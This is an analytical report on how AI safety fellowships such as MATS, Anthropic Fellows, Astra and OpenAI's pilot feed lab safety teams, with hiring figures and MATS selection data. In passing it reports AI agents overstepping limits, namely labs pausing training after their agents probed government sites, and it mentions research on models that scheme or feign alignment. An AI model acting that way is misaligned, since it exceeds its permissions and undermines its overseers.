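# From fellowships to AI lab safety teams: hiring pipelines and accumulated credentials in alignment careers

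## How does someone get from a fellowship to a safety team at an AI lab?

An AI safety fellowship is a paid research placement, usually of three to six months, in which someone new to the field works on a project under an experienced researcher, the mentor. The mentor typically suggests the project, meets the fellow about once a week, and afterwards often serves as a co-author and job reference. Many mentors work at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Each lab has one or more safety teams, which research how to keep its models secure, monitored and aligned with what people intend. Many people on these teams first came in through a fellowship.

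A fellow leaves with training and a credential, a visible marker that later selectors can use to judge applicants. A paper with known co-authors is also a credential, as is a recommendation from someone the selectors trust. One credential can help a fellow earn the next. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage when an early gain raises the chance of later gains, so that small initial differences grow. The closely related Matthew effect, which Robert Merton named in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, is the tendency for credit and resources to go to those who already have them. Whether alignment careers follow this pattern depends a good deal on how their steps connect.

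### From a first course to a job offer

A physics graduate or software engineer who wants to work on AI safety but knows nobody in the field often starts with an online course, for instance from the training organization BlueDot Impact, and then does a small project. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with mentors for three months of part-time, remote work. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. The organization Kairos hosts it, according to *SPAR program*. Beginners can meet lab staff even at this stage, since SPAR says its past mentors include staff of Google DeepMind, the think tank RAND and Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even when nobody can trust them.

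Others start with engineering skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London. Its organizers report that alumni have gone on to MATS, the largest full-time fellowship covered here, and to LASR Labs and Pivotal, two smaller fellowships in London. ARENA's organizers counted 26 in-person participants in the May and June 2026 round. AI Safety Camp, an older online program, puts volunteers into project teams for a few months.

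None of this is formally required. MATS accepts people with no AI safety experience, and Anthropic tells applicants to its own fellowship that they don't need a PhD, a machine learning background or publications. Individual mentors can be far more demanding. *Google DeepMind*, MATS's description of the project group that the lab leads there, lists what the mentors expect of fellows: basic competence in training language models and designing sound experiments, and knowledge of the literature on deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might feign good behavior. Someone could learn all that alone, but a term at SPAR or ARENA is the more obvious way.

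The next step is the application. At MATS, the first stage takes a few hours and consists of two long written answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Applicants to the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. Those who advance apply to "streams", which are project groups each led by one mentor or team, and rank the ones they want. Mentors read the applications, often add interviews or work tests, and rank the applicants. A matching process combines both rankings, so mentors have a large say in which fellows they supervise.

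MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the "megastream", a pool of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere who share one application. At the start of the program, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and then state their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes their primary mentor. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles. At the end of the program, fellows present their work at a symposium.

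Ten or twelve weeks is short for a research paper, which is one reason extensions matter so much. MATS funds a further six to twelve months of work, and says it pays $7,680 a month during this phase and accepts more than 80% of those who apply. It reported that 75 of 98 researchers in one earlier cohort stayed on. MATS says megastream fellows frequently get money and continued mentorship to finish their project, usually ending in a paper on which they are first or joint first author. In August 2026 MATS also opened a Residency, which supports a researcher's own agenda for 6 to 24 months. Anyone who did the fellowship, extension and Residency at full length would spend over three years with MATS before looking for a job elsewhere.

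By then the fellow has a paper and a mentor who can vouch for it. The mentor's reference may already have helped, because some people do two or three fellowships in a row, and fellowships check references too. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications to another large fellowship, asks for at least two references and encourages applicants to include one from Constellation's network if they can.

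A fellow may get a job offer from the host or apply like anyone else. In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic did not guarantee fellows a job, but it said that strong performance could indicate fit and that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. According to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), applicants to Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team submit a CV with a short, blunt note on fit and motivation, then have a screening interview. A fairly small number of candidates go on to about four remote interviews, followed by interviews with particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

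They find it especially hard to judge from a CV whether a candidate shares the team's mission, and they advise people whose past jobs do not "legibly" address extreme AI risks to explain why they want to switch. A safety fellowship on the CV already provides much of that explanation, so it helps even people who apply cold.

### Who pays and who mentors

A lab-run fellowship is funded and supervised by a frontier lab itself. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one. MATS and Astra are run by nonprofits, which pay the fellows and recruit mentors from many organizations, including the labs.

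MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, began in the winter of 2021–22 as a small program with links to Stanford. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far, had places for 120 fellows with 100 mentors. MATS then added an autumn cohort, which it described as part of a move to three fellowships a year. By the call for winter 2027 applications, it counted 631 alumni. Pay rose from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 for winter 2027, on top of housing, meals and travel. The seven tracks now range from experiments and theory to policy, biosecurity and founding new organizations.

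The Anthropic Fellows Program grew even faster. Anthropic announced it in late 2024 for a first cohort of 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work for four months under Anthropic researchers, with about $15,000 a month for computing, and aim to produce a public result such as a paper. They mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, so an Anthropic fellow often has much the same tools as a MATS fellow. The lab-run program differs in its funding and in that the supervisor's employer is also the fellow's likely future employer.

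OpenAI followed in April 2026, when *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a pilot to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows will have OpenAI mentors but no access to internal systems. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) gives the pay as $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic's US rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* recounts that OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, so a fellow there cannot count on a particular team lasting long enough to hire them. Safety work at the company continues in other groups, though, and MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tentatively lists 18 OpenAI employees as mentors for a MATS stream.

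Google DeepMind appears to have no safety fellowship of its own. Its closest in-house program is the *Student Researcher Program*, which offers paid internships of 12 to 24 weeks across Google's AI teams. The program is open only to enrolled students and is not specific to safety. The lab's safety researchers mentor through outside programs such as MATS, where their London-based stream studies how to detect and limit "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its overseers. Farquhar and Shah encourage team members to advise outside projects, which they regard as an investment in the field. They note that many of the people the team advised now work in safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

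Astra, the flagship fellowship of the Berkeley research center Constellation, lasts five months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says that many fellows "are expected to join organizations that are participating in Astra". London has similar but shorter programs. LASR Labs pays £11,000 for 13 weeks of full-time work, and Pivotal takes about 25 fellows for nine weeks and can extend strong projects by up to six months.

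| Program | Run and paid for by | Mentors | Length and pay | Size, where announced | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Nonprofit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood and others | 12 weeks; $6,400 a month plus housing and meals | 120 in summer 2026 | Applications closed; next start January 19, 2027 |
| Constellation's Astra | Nonprofit | Redwood, Truthful AI and others | 5 months; $8,400 a month | – | Cohort scheduled to February 2027; list open for the next |
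| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | Anthropic staff | 4 months; $3,850 a week | Over 200 since early 2025 | Rolling applications; next start January 2027 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI staff | Nearly 5 months; $3,850 a week | – | Pilot scheduled to February 5, 2027 |

The two labs pay the equivalent of roughly $16,700 a month, about twice Astra's stipend and more than two and a half times the cash part of MATS's. Someone with offers from several programs has a financial reason to take a lab's offer, provided they can work legally in the country, since Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

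In practice, the two models overlap much more than the table suggests. Constellation handles applications for Anthropic's program, runs the Berkeley workspace where many of that program's fellows work, and also provides desks for OpenAI's fellows. Its list of Astra mentors includes researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, marked with an asterisk to show that they take part through their own lab's fellowship. One of those OpenAI researchers is also listed as a MATS mentor, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood mentors for both MATS and Astra. An applicant rejected by one program may well be assessed by the same people at the next.

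### Anthropic's fellowships beyond safety

In January 2026, Anthropic's fellowships were all in safety or security. The company had two postings open, one for its general safety program and one for AI Security Fellows, who work on using AI to defend code and infrastructure. In both, it sought people "excited to transition into full-time empirical AI safety research".

Anthropic's fellowship no longer covers only safety, so an engineer can now enter the company through it without ever working on a safety problem. By September 1, USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, was advertising five fellowship tracks to its students: AI safety, AI security, ML systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the same split as a departure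 from an exclusive focus on safety. ML systems work makes training and running models faster and cheaper. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is central to making models more capable, though safety researchers use it too.

In October 2026 Anthropic opened applications for two more fellowships for January 2027. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, STEM Fellows will build datasets, simulations and tests of whether Claude, Anthropic's model, can plan experiments and interpret raw data. Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, will design tests and training environments for questions with no single checkable answer. More than 20 STEM Fellows had already taken part in a pilot, and Anthropic says their material now informs Claude's training.

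Anthropic's newer fellowships pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, compared with about $65,000 on the older tracks, and the work feeds directly into the company's product. They are also much less open to beginners. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports that STEM applicants need a PhD and several years of experience. Anyone counting "Anthropic fellows" as new safety researchers will now need to know which track they were in, but Anthropic doesn't break down its own total of more than 200.

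In the summer before the October announcement, both labs halted some of their work after security incidents with their own AI agents. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that OpenAI had stopped training its newest models. No fellowship seems to have closed or changed its terms as a result, which is not very surprising because fellows at both labs work largely or wholly outside the internal systems that the pauses affected. MATS still lists mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for its winter cohort. The only visible change is the two new Anthropic fellowships, but nothing beyond the timing connects them to the pauses, and the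 STEM pilot had begun earlier in the year.

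## How many fellows are hired by the labs?

Anthropic says that over 35% of its past safety fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety, according to the page advertising its January 2027 cohort. It appears to be the only frontier lab that publishes such figures. Its earlier figures were for offers rather than hires. In January 2026, it reported full-time offers to over 40% of earlier fellows. That spring, in a posting for the cohort starting in July, it said that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer.

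### Offers and hires at Anthropic

Those numbers fall slightly each time, but they mix offers with hires, which are different measures. A fellow who turns down an offer, perhaps for a PhD or a nonprofit job, counts towards the offer rate but not the hiring rate. A fellow who leaves without an offer but successfully applies a year later would count as a hire, since Anthropic only says that fellows "subsequently joined". The hiring figure also leaves out anyone who joined to work on something other than safety, which will matter more as the newer fellowships in reinforcement learning and performance engineering produce alumni.

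Dividing 35 by 40 suggests that almost nine in ten fellows accept their offers, but this estimate is unreliable because Anthropic published the two percentages months apart, probably for different sets of cohorts, and gave both as minimums. The range of 25–50% may be the most informative of the three figures. Anthropic doesn't explain it, but it seems to mean that the odds vary a lot between cohorts. Some of that variation would come from the cohorts being small. Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 fellows, so each extra offer would have raised the rate by seven to ten percentage points.

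Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows were hired. Multiplying the 35% hiring rate by the more than 200 participants could give too high a number, because that total may include current fellows, whom the rate presumably excludes. Anthropic also doesn't say how long after the fellowship it checks whether fellows have been hired. Fellows who finished last month have had much less time to be hired than those who finished in 2025, and recent cohorts make up most of the total in a fast-growing program.

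### Compared with an ordinary internship

An ordinary internship is more likely to end in a job. The National Association of Colleges and Employers surveys US employers about their interns every year, and 284 took part in the latest round, between October 2025 and January 2026. According to the association's *Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years*, 63.1% of interns from 2024–25 became full-time employees, and 88.3% of those who got an offer accepted it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an offer rate of about 71%, well above the top of Anthropic's range.

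That was an unusually good year. *Intern Offer and Conversion Rates Fall, Acceptances Rise* (Collins) reports that 62% of 2024 interns received offers, the lowest rate in five years. Employers with in-person internships made offers to 72% of interns on average, compared with about 56% at employers with hybrid ones. Anthropic's fellows work in shared spaces in Berkeley or London, or remotely, so 56% may be the fairer benchmark, though it is still higher than any offer rate Anthropic has given.

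US law firms are an extreme case. NALP (2026), an association for legal recruiting and careers staff, reports that firms made offers to 97% of the second-year law students who spent the summer of 2025 with them, and that 89.4% of those students accepted, so about 87% of all the summer students took the job. In effect, the firms decide whom to hire before the summer begins.

The gap is probably due largely to the programs' different purposes. Most employers run internships to fill jobs they already expect to have. NACE advises them to work out how many interns they can absorb before deciding how many to take, and its president describes internships as a way to "recruit once, hire twice" in *Employers Plan to Expand Summer Intern Hiring This Year* (2026). Anthropic does recruit through its fellowship, but it also wants to bring more people into safety research generally, and says it has helped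 many more fellows into safety work elsewhere. A fellow who joins a good nonprofit lowers the conversion rate, but Anthropic presumably doesn't consider that a failure.

The internship figures aren't very helpful to someone deciding whether to apply. They would need to be compared with the success rate of people who apply to the same safety teams without a prior connection, and Anthropic doesn't seem to publish that rate.

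### Alumni who work on AI safety

MATS and Astra send people to many organizations, so they have no conversion rate in the same sense. Instead, they report the share of alumni who work on safety at any organization. In 2025, while recruiting for its ninth cohort, MATS said that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. That included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organizations, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do) and Apollo Research (which tests models for scheming). Because the figure combines all these organizations, the three labs could account for most of the 200 or for a few dozen.

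MATS said when advertising its summer 2026 cohort that about 80% of alumni worked directly in safety or security. Its earlier claim covered only people who had finished before 2025. Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now have full-time safety roles, which, like those of MATS alumni, are spread across labs, nonprofits and government bodies.

People can also work on safety without an employer. MATS published a follow-up of the 36 people who did its extension in the spring and summer of 2024, 18 of whom responded about five months after the extension ended. Of these 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, 22% were doing PhDs, and three people had no job. MATS reported that 6% were at technical safety organizations, but elsewhere in the same write-up it reported about 17% at "established orgs".

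Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded, although several had tried. One person got a technical job at a lab, but not in safety. In a separate survey as the extension ended, most of the 16 respondents worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned that top labs ask for three to five years of engineering experience. MATS pointed to a gap between the number of safety jobs and the number of researchers who wanted them.

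That sample was tiny, and the job market has changed since. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold each year. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to a fellow's chances now. It is still a good reason to be careful with any percentage of alumni "working on AI safety", because 61% of respondents were doing so while apparently none of those who wanted a safety job at a lab had one.

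### The 2025 alumni survey

One table seems to give the number that MATS's public claims leave out. It comes from an unsigned working analysis of MATS application data, generated on 10 May 2026 and publicly available online. Its written takeaways don't always match its tables. Here, the share of respondents at AI safety organizations is 50–80% or more in the takeaways but 83–100% in the table, so the table is safer to rely on.

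The data come from a survey MATS sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The table covers 106 of the 123 people who answered, each listed under the last cohort they took part in. Cohort numbers ending in .1 are extension phases. The analysis gives only percentages, so the numbers of people below are calculated from those.

| Last cohort | Respondents | Any publication | Top-tier conference paper | Funding after MATS | AI safety organization | "Frontier lab" |
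|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 (90%) | 8 (80%) |
| 5.0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 (83%) | 3 (50%) |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| 6.0 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 11 (100%) | 10 (91%) |
| 6.1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 (100%) | 8 (67%) |
| 7.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |
| 7.1 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| 8.0 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 (100%) | 13 (87%) |
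| 8.1 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 17 (94%) | 18 (100%) |

The last column totals 86 of 106 people, or 81%. If that were a hiring rate, MATS would be placing alumni at frontier labs at more than twice the rate that Anthropic hires its own fellows.

The table's frontier lab figure almost certainly isn't a count of fellows hired by the labs. The table also has 101 people at AI safety organizations, so at least 81 people must appear in both columns. Someone on Anthropic's safety team could reasonably count as both. But if the columns meant what they seem to mean, at least three quarters of the respondents would have had safety jobs at frontier labs, leaving very few for the nonprofits and government bodies on MATS's own list.

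The figure for the newest cohort is even harder to explain. Cohort 8.1 is the extension of the summer 2025 program, and the table lists all 18 of its respondents at a frontier lab in the third quarter of 2025, when they can barely have started the extension. Around the same time, MATS was advertising that most researchers from its last program were staying on for another six months.

The analysis doesn't define "frontier lab". It counts a blank answer as a no, so blanks can't have inflated the column. The category may include any AI company, or the employer of a fellow's mentor, but that is a guess.

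Even with a clear definition, the sample would be a problem. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, and only around a quarter of them are in the survey. Those with a good job to report were probably more willing to answer. Cohort 5.1 had 36 people, and the four who responded are too few to represent it. All four count as being at a frontier lab, but when MATS contacted 18 people from the cohort at the end of 2024, it mentioned only one who had joined a lab. A few may have found lab jobs in the months between.

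### Fellows who do another fellowship

Looking people up avoids some of these problems. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which was online by February 2026, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 past and current fellows from nine programs that he thought could lead directly to a job. The largest groups came from MATS, the governance institute GovAI, the research fellowships ERA and Pivotal, and Talos Network, which focuses on placing people in jobs.

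He found that 139 of the 647, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship, before or after the one in question.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
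| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

ERA's fellows were about twice as likely to do another program afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true of MATS fellows. ERA therefore looks more like a step towards other programs, and MATS more like the last program before a job. Clay counted direct links between MATS and other programs, in either direction, and found 13 with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. Some people do go from a beginners' program to MATS, but about 85% of the MATS profiles listed no earlier fellowship. The true share is probably lower because, as Clay points out, people are less likely to put a junior program on LinkedIn once they have done a more competitive one.

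Clay thought it inefficient that more than one in ten fellows went on to a further fellowship. A commenter who had separately found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before was less worried, and compared it to students doing several internships before graduating. That comparison seems right to me for careers, but repeat fellowships complicate the counting.

Someone who did ERA, then MATS, and then joined Anthropic can appear in both programs' success figures, so adding up the programs' placements can count the same person twice.

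Clay is much more tentative about where fellows end up working. He estimated that about 80% were still in AI safety, the same as MATS's own figure, and that most of these people worked at nonprofits. He got those results from a quick pass with AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as safety work, and he asks readers to treat them as a rough indication. If they are about right, the labs' safety teams employ less than 40% of all the people profiled, because more than half of the 80% in safety are at nonprofits and the rest include people at other companies, in government and at universities. The share could be higher for MATS alone, since several of the nine fellowships train people for policy work.

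He also roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. A common worry is that safety fellowships end up training staff for the teams that make models more capable. By this estimate, few fellows join those teams, but it excludes everyone on a lab's safety team.

Clay estimates that the LinkedIn profiles he found cover a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter noted that Clay had found 218 people from MATS, while MATS claimed 446. People who have left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship, which would make the 80% too high. Some senior researchers may also have removed the fellowship from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages, but the commenter thought this less likely.

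### How many lab safety staff were once fellows?

All of these figures come from following fellows into their jobs. To judge how much the labs depend on fellowships, one would need to know what share of lab staff were once fellows. That share can be very different from the share of fellows who are hired. If a lab takes 100 fellows, then hires 35 of them and 15 other people in the same period, it has hired 35% of its fellows, but 70% of its new staff came through the fellowship.

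No lab appears to have published the share of its current safety staff who came through fellowships. The closest evidence is a job advertisement for someone to run Anthropic's program, in which Anthropic wrote that "in recent months" its fellowship and similar programs had led to "a majority" of its research papers and new hires to its Alignment Science team. The advertisement is undated, but it describes a two-month program with a possible four-month extension, so it predates the current four-month format. The statement covers only recent hires to one team, and "similar programs" presumably includes MATS.

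The advertisement's figure and the growth rate that Kidd mentioned allow a rough estimate of how much of the team came through fellowships. If a team triples in a year, two thirds of its members at the end are newcomers. If just over half of those newcomers came through fellowships, then so did more than a third of the whole team, even if none of the original members did. After a second year at the same pace, newcomers would make up eight ninths of the team, and the share from fellowships would be above 44%. This assumes that nobody leaves and that the pattern of "recent months" lasted, and it relies on one line in an advertisement and a remark by the head of a program that supplies such hires. The real share for that team is probably not tiny, but the calculation doesn't support a much more precise conclusion.

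There is even less information about the other labs. OpenAI's pilot fellowship is too new to have a hiring record, and Google DeepMind's safety researchers have not said how many of their former advisees now work in the field. Clay says his dataset could help show which labs hire from which fellowships, but a proper answer would also require a list of each lab's safety staff, including people who never did a fellowship.

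## Who gets into the programs, and how much do existing ties help?

Anthropic once reported that most new hires on its Alignment Science team came through fellowships. When a safety team hires this way, the people who choose the fellows also have a large say in who works at the lab. The most detailed public data on how they choose covers MATS's summer 2026 round. It comes from the same unsigned analysis as the 2025 alumni table. That analysis is a set of short write-ups, each titled with a code and a question. The figures below again come from the tables, not the written summaries.

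### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants. Its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number who remained after each step.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
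| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

MATS used a language model to screen the initial applications, which removed about a tenth of them. A language model then graded the rest against a rubric, and this cut 1,187 people, more than all the other steps combined. Mentors took part only in the final stage, when applicants chose streams. By then, two thirds of the people who would get no offer were out of the process. All 189 people whom mentors ranked got an offer or a place on the waiting list.

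Competition to get into MATS became much stiffer between two consecutive cohorts. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,296 completed applications for the first and 2,210 for the second, including a few duplicates. MATS had also shortened the form, so most people finished it in one or two hours, which probably attracted some applicants who wouldn't have bothered before.

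Finalists who applied to more streams generally did better. *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that mentors ranked 5.5% of finalists who chose one or two streams and 29.5% of those who chose 16 to 20. Stronger candidates also applied more widely. But in a model that included both stream count and rubric score, stream count had the larger standardized coefficient (0.28 against 0.19), which contradicts the write-up's conclusion that its effect is small. Some of this may still reflect differences that the rubric missed, such as a broader range of interests. MATS sets no limit on the number of streams, so applying widely is an advantage open even to people with no contacts.

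### The composite score

On the empirical track, which 1,683 applicants had selected, the rubric produced a single number called the composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research skills score by a "relevance multiplier" based on how well the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. The multiplier was 1.0 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

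Suppose an applicant scores 0.8 for research skills and 0.7 for each of the other two, on a scale from 0 to 1. With directly relevant experience, the composite is 0.40 + 0.245 + 0.105 = 0.75. With distant experience, the research part falls from 0.40 to 0.24, which lowers the composite to 0.59. Even a perfect research score would raise the research part only to 0.50 × 1.0 × 0.60 = 0.30, still below 0.40.

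Real composites run from 0 to 4. On that scale, the same person would score 3.0 with relevant experience and about 2.4 without it. The average for empirical finalists was 2.46, so the experience would move the person from slightly below average to well above it.

Early contact with the field therefore helps before any mentor has seen the application. A physicist who spent a term on a SPAR project could have directly relevant experience that a better physicist who spent the term on physics probably lacks. Favoring such experience may be reasonable for a 12-week program, which leaves little time to learn a new subject, but it means applicants benefit from having already found a way into the field elsewhere.

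MATS chose the weights by judgment. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tests them by finding which weights would best have predicted the mentors' rankings. It measures this by AUC, the chance that a score places a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among 480 finalists, the best weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, a difference that could be due to chance. They put nothing on machine learning engineering and more on mathematics than MATS had. Changing the relevance multipliers made almost no difference. This only tests whether the composite matches what mentors want, and mentors could be wrong about who will do good research.

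Mentors agreed only moderately with the composite score. According to *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the score predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but much of that is because applicants with low scores rarely reached a mentor who could rank them. Among finalists, the AUC was 0.68. Even so, about 97 of the 147 empirical applicants whom mentors ranked had composite scores in the top fifth.

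In the table, mentors ranked 19% of the finalists in the lowest tenth and 30% of those in the third-lowest tenth, compared with 38% in the highest. A summary in *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* nonetheless recommends a cutoff around the 30th to 40th percentile of finalists, claiming that mentors essentially never rank anyone below it. That cutoff would have removed people whom mentors wanted.

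Individual mentors also differed widely. *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with how each of 25 streams ranked its applicants, and finds correlations from −0.60 to +0.88. Most streams ranked ten people or fewer, so much of that range is probably due to chance, though research areas also seem to require different skills.

### Referees from AI safety organizations

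In its guide *How to get into MATS*, MATS tells applicants to cultivate "credible references" and connect with the alignment community. The 2026 figures suggest this is good advice. Each applicant could name up to two referees, and *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* groups the referees by where they work.

| Referee's workplace | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with | Ranked, without |
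|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University, in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI or machine learning company | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

MATS applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization were nearly three times as likely as others to end up on a mentor's list. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because MATS collected references at the second stage and the group without such a referee includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom had presumably dropped out before giving one. Among applicants who had only other kinds of referee, 8.9% ended up on a list, so those with an AI safety referee were still about twice as likely to do so.

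The difference also appeared among finalists, whose references mentors could read. The AUC for having an AI safety referee was 0.568 in this group, which for a yes-or-no marker means that such referees were about 14 percentage points more common among the finalists whom mentors ranked than among the rest. The difference among all applicants was 16 points, so most of the advantage remained after applicants were screened with the rubric.

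Having a referee at an AI safety organization helps applicants get in, but most people who get in don't have one. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no such referee.

Taking part in AI safety activities seems to count for less. In *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of different kinds of earlier involvement applicants listed, such as courses and research programs, barely predicted ranking (AUC 0.525, where 0.5 is chance). Years spent on AI safety did a little better (0.597), as did agreement with MATS about which AI risks matter most. A long list of courses may therefore help an applicant less than one supervisor who can describe their work. The count is crude, though, because it treats a weekend course and a year of research the same.

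This evidence doesn't show whether mentors favor connected applicants or whether those applicants are better. The previous cohort allows a partial test because its mentors later rated the fellows. If mentors had held applicants with AI safety referees to a lower standard, those fellows should have done worse on average in the program, but they did slightly better. *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 for the 32 fellows with such a referee and 7.31 for the 54 without, a difference of 0.33 before rounding.

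The gap of 0.33 is small and could easily be chance, since the groups had 32 and 54 fellows and the middle half of that cohort's ratings ran from 6.75 to 8.25, according to *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. Mentors may also have been kinder to fellows whose referees they knew. And fellows with AI safety referees could have faced a lower standard at the margin without it showing in the average, if a few excellent ones made up for some weak ones.

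The referee's workplace also didn't help predict mentor ratings beyond the scores MATS already had. For 59 of these fellows, a model based on four scores from the central application review explained 18.3% of the variation in mentor ratings. Adding whether the fellow had an AI safety referee left that figure unchanged. One of the four scores was for AI safety motivation, so reviewers may already have given credit for the same background. What the referee writes could still be informative.

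### People who apply again

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and they made up nearly half of those whom mentors ranked. *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* gives the rates for all applicants and for finalists on the empirical track.

| Group | Returning applicants | First-time applicants | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, ranked | 15.2% | 6.2% | 2.4 | 9.0 points |
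| Empirical finalists, ranked | 25.9% | 14.6% | 1.8 | 11.3 points |
| Empirical finalists, average composite | 2.51 | 2.44 | – | 0.07 |

Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to become empirical finalists, and then about 1.8 times as likely to get a ranking from a mentor. If anything, the mentors' stage contributed slightly more to their advantage than the earlier steps, although the write-up's summary attributes the advantage mainly to those steps. The gap in percentage points also grows at the final stage, while the summary concludes that the gap narrows, which is true only of the ratio.

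Mentors evidently favored something about returning applicants that the composite barely captured. People who came close the first time may be the most likely to try again. Returning applicants may also have learned how to choose streams, or met some of the mentors in the meantime. Some could be former fellows, since about a tenth of each cohort has done MATS before. The form recorded only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they had got, so the analysis can't separate these explanations, and a rejected applicant can't take the 25.9% as their own chance next time.

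### Ways around the score

*A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three ways applicants could reach the final stage despite a low composite score.

The first special route was taking part in one particular mentor's own training program. Of 23 trainees who also went through MATS's regular process, nine passed the rubric stage and 14 did not. Five of the nine who passed (56%) and eight of the 14 who failed (57%) ended up on a ranked list, so passing made no visible difference. The 14 had an average composite score of 2.12, clearly below that of other finalists. None of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed the rubric stage and had no special route were ranked.

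This is the clearest case in the analysis of a tie outweighing the score. The mentor wasn't necessarily being unfair. The mentor had already chosen these people once and seen them work, and may have had better evidence than a rubric score of which of them could do the research. The mentor also ran a separate selection process in parallel with MATS's, so the trainees didn't face the same test as everyone else. With 23 people and one mentor, the figures can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

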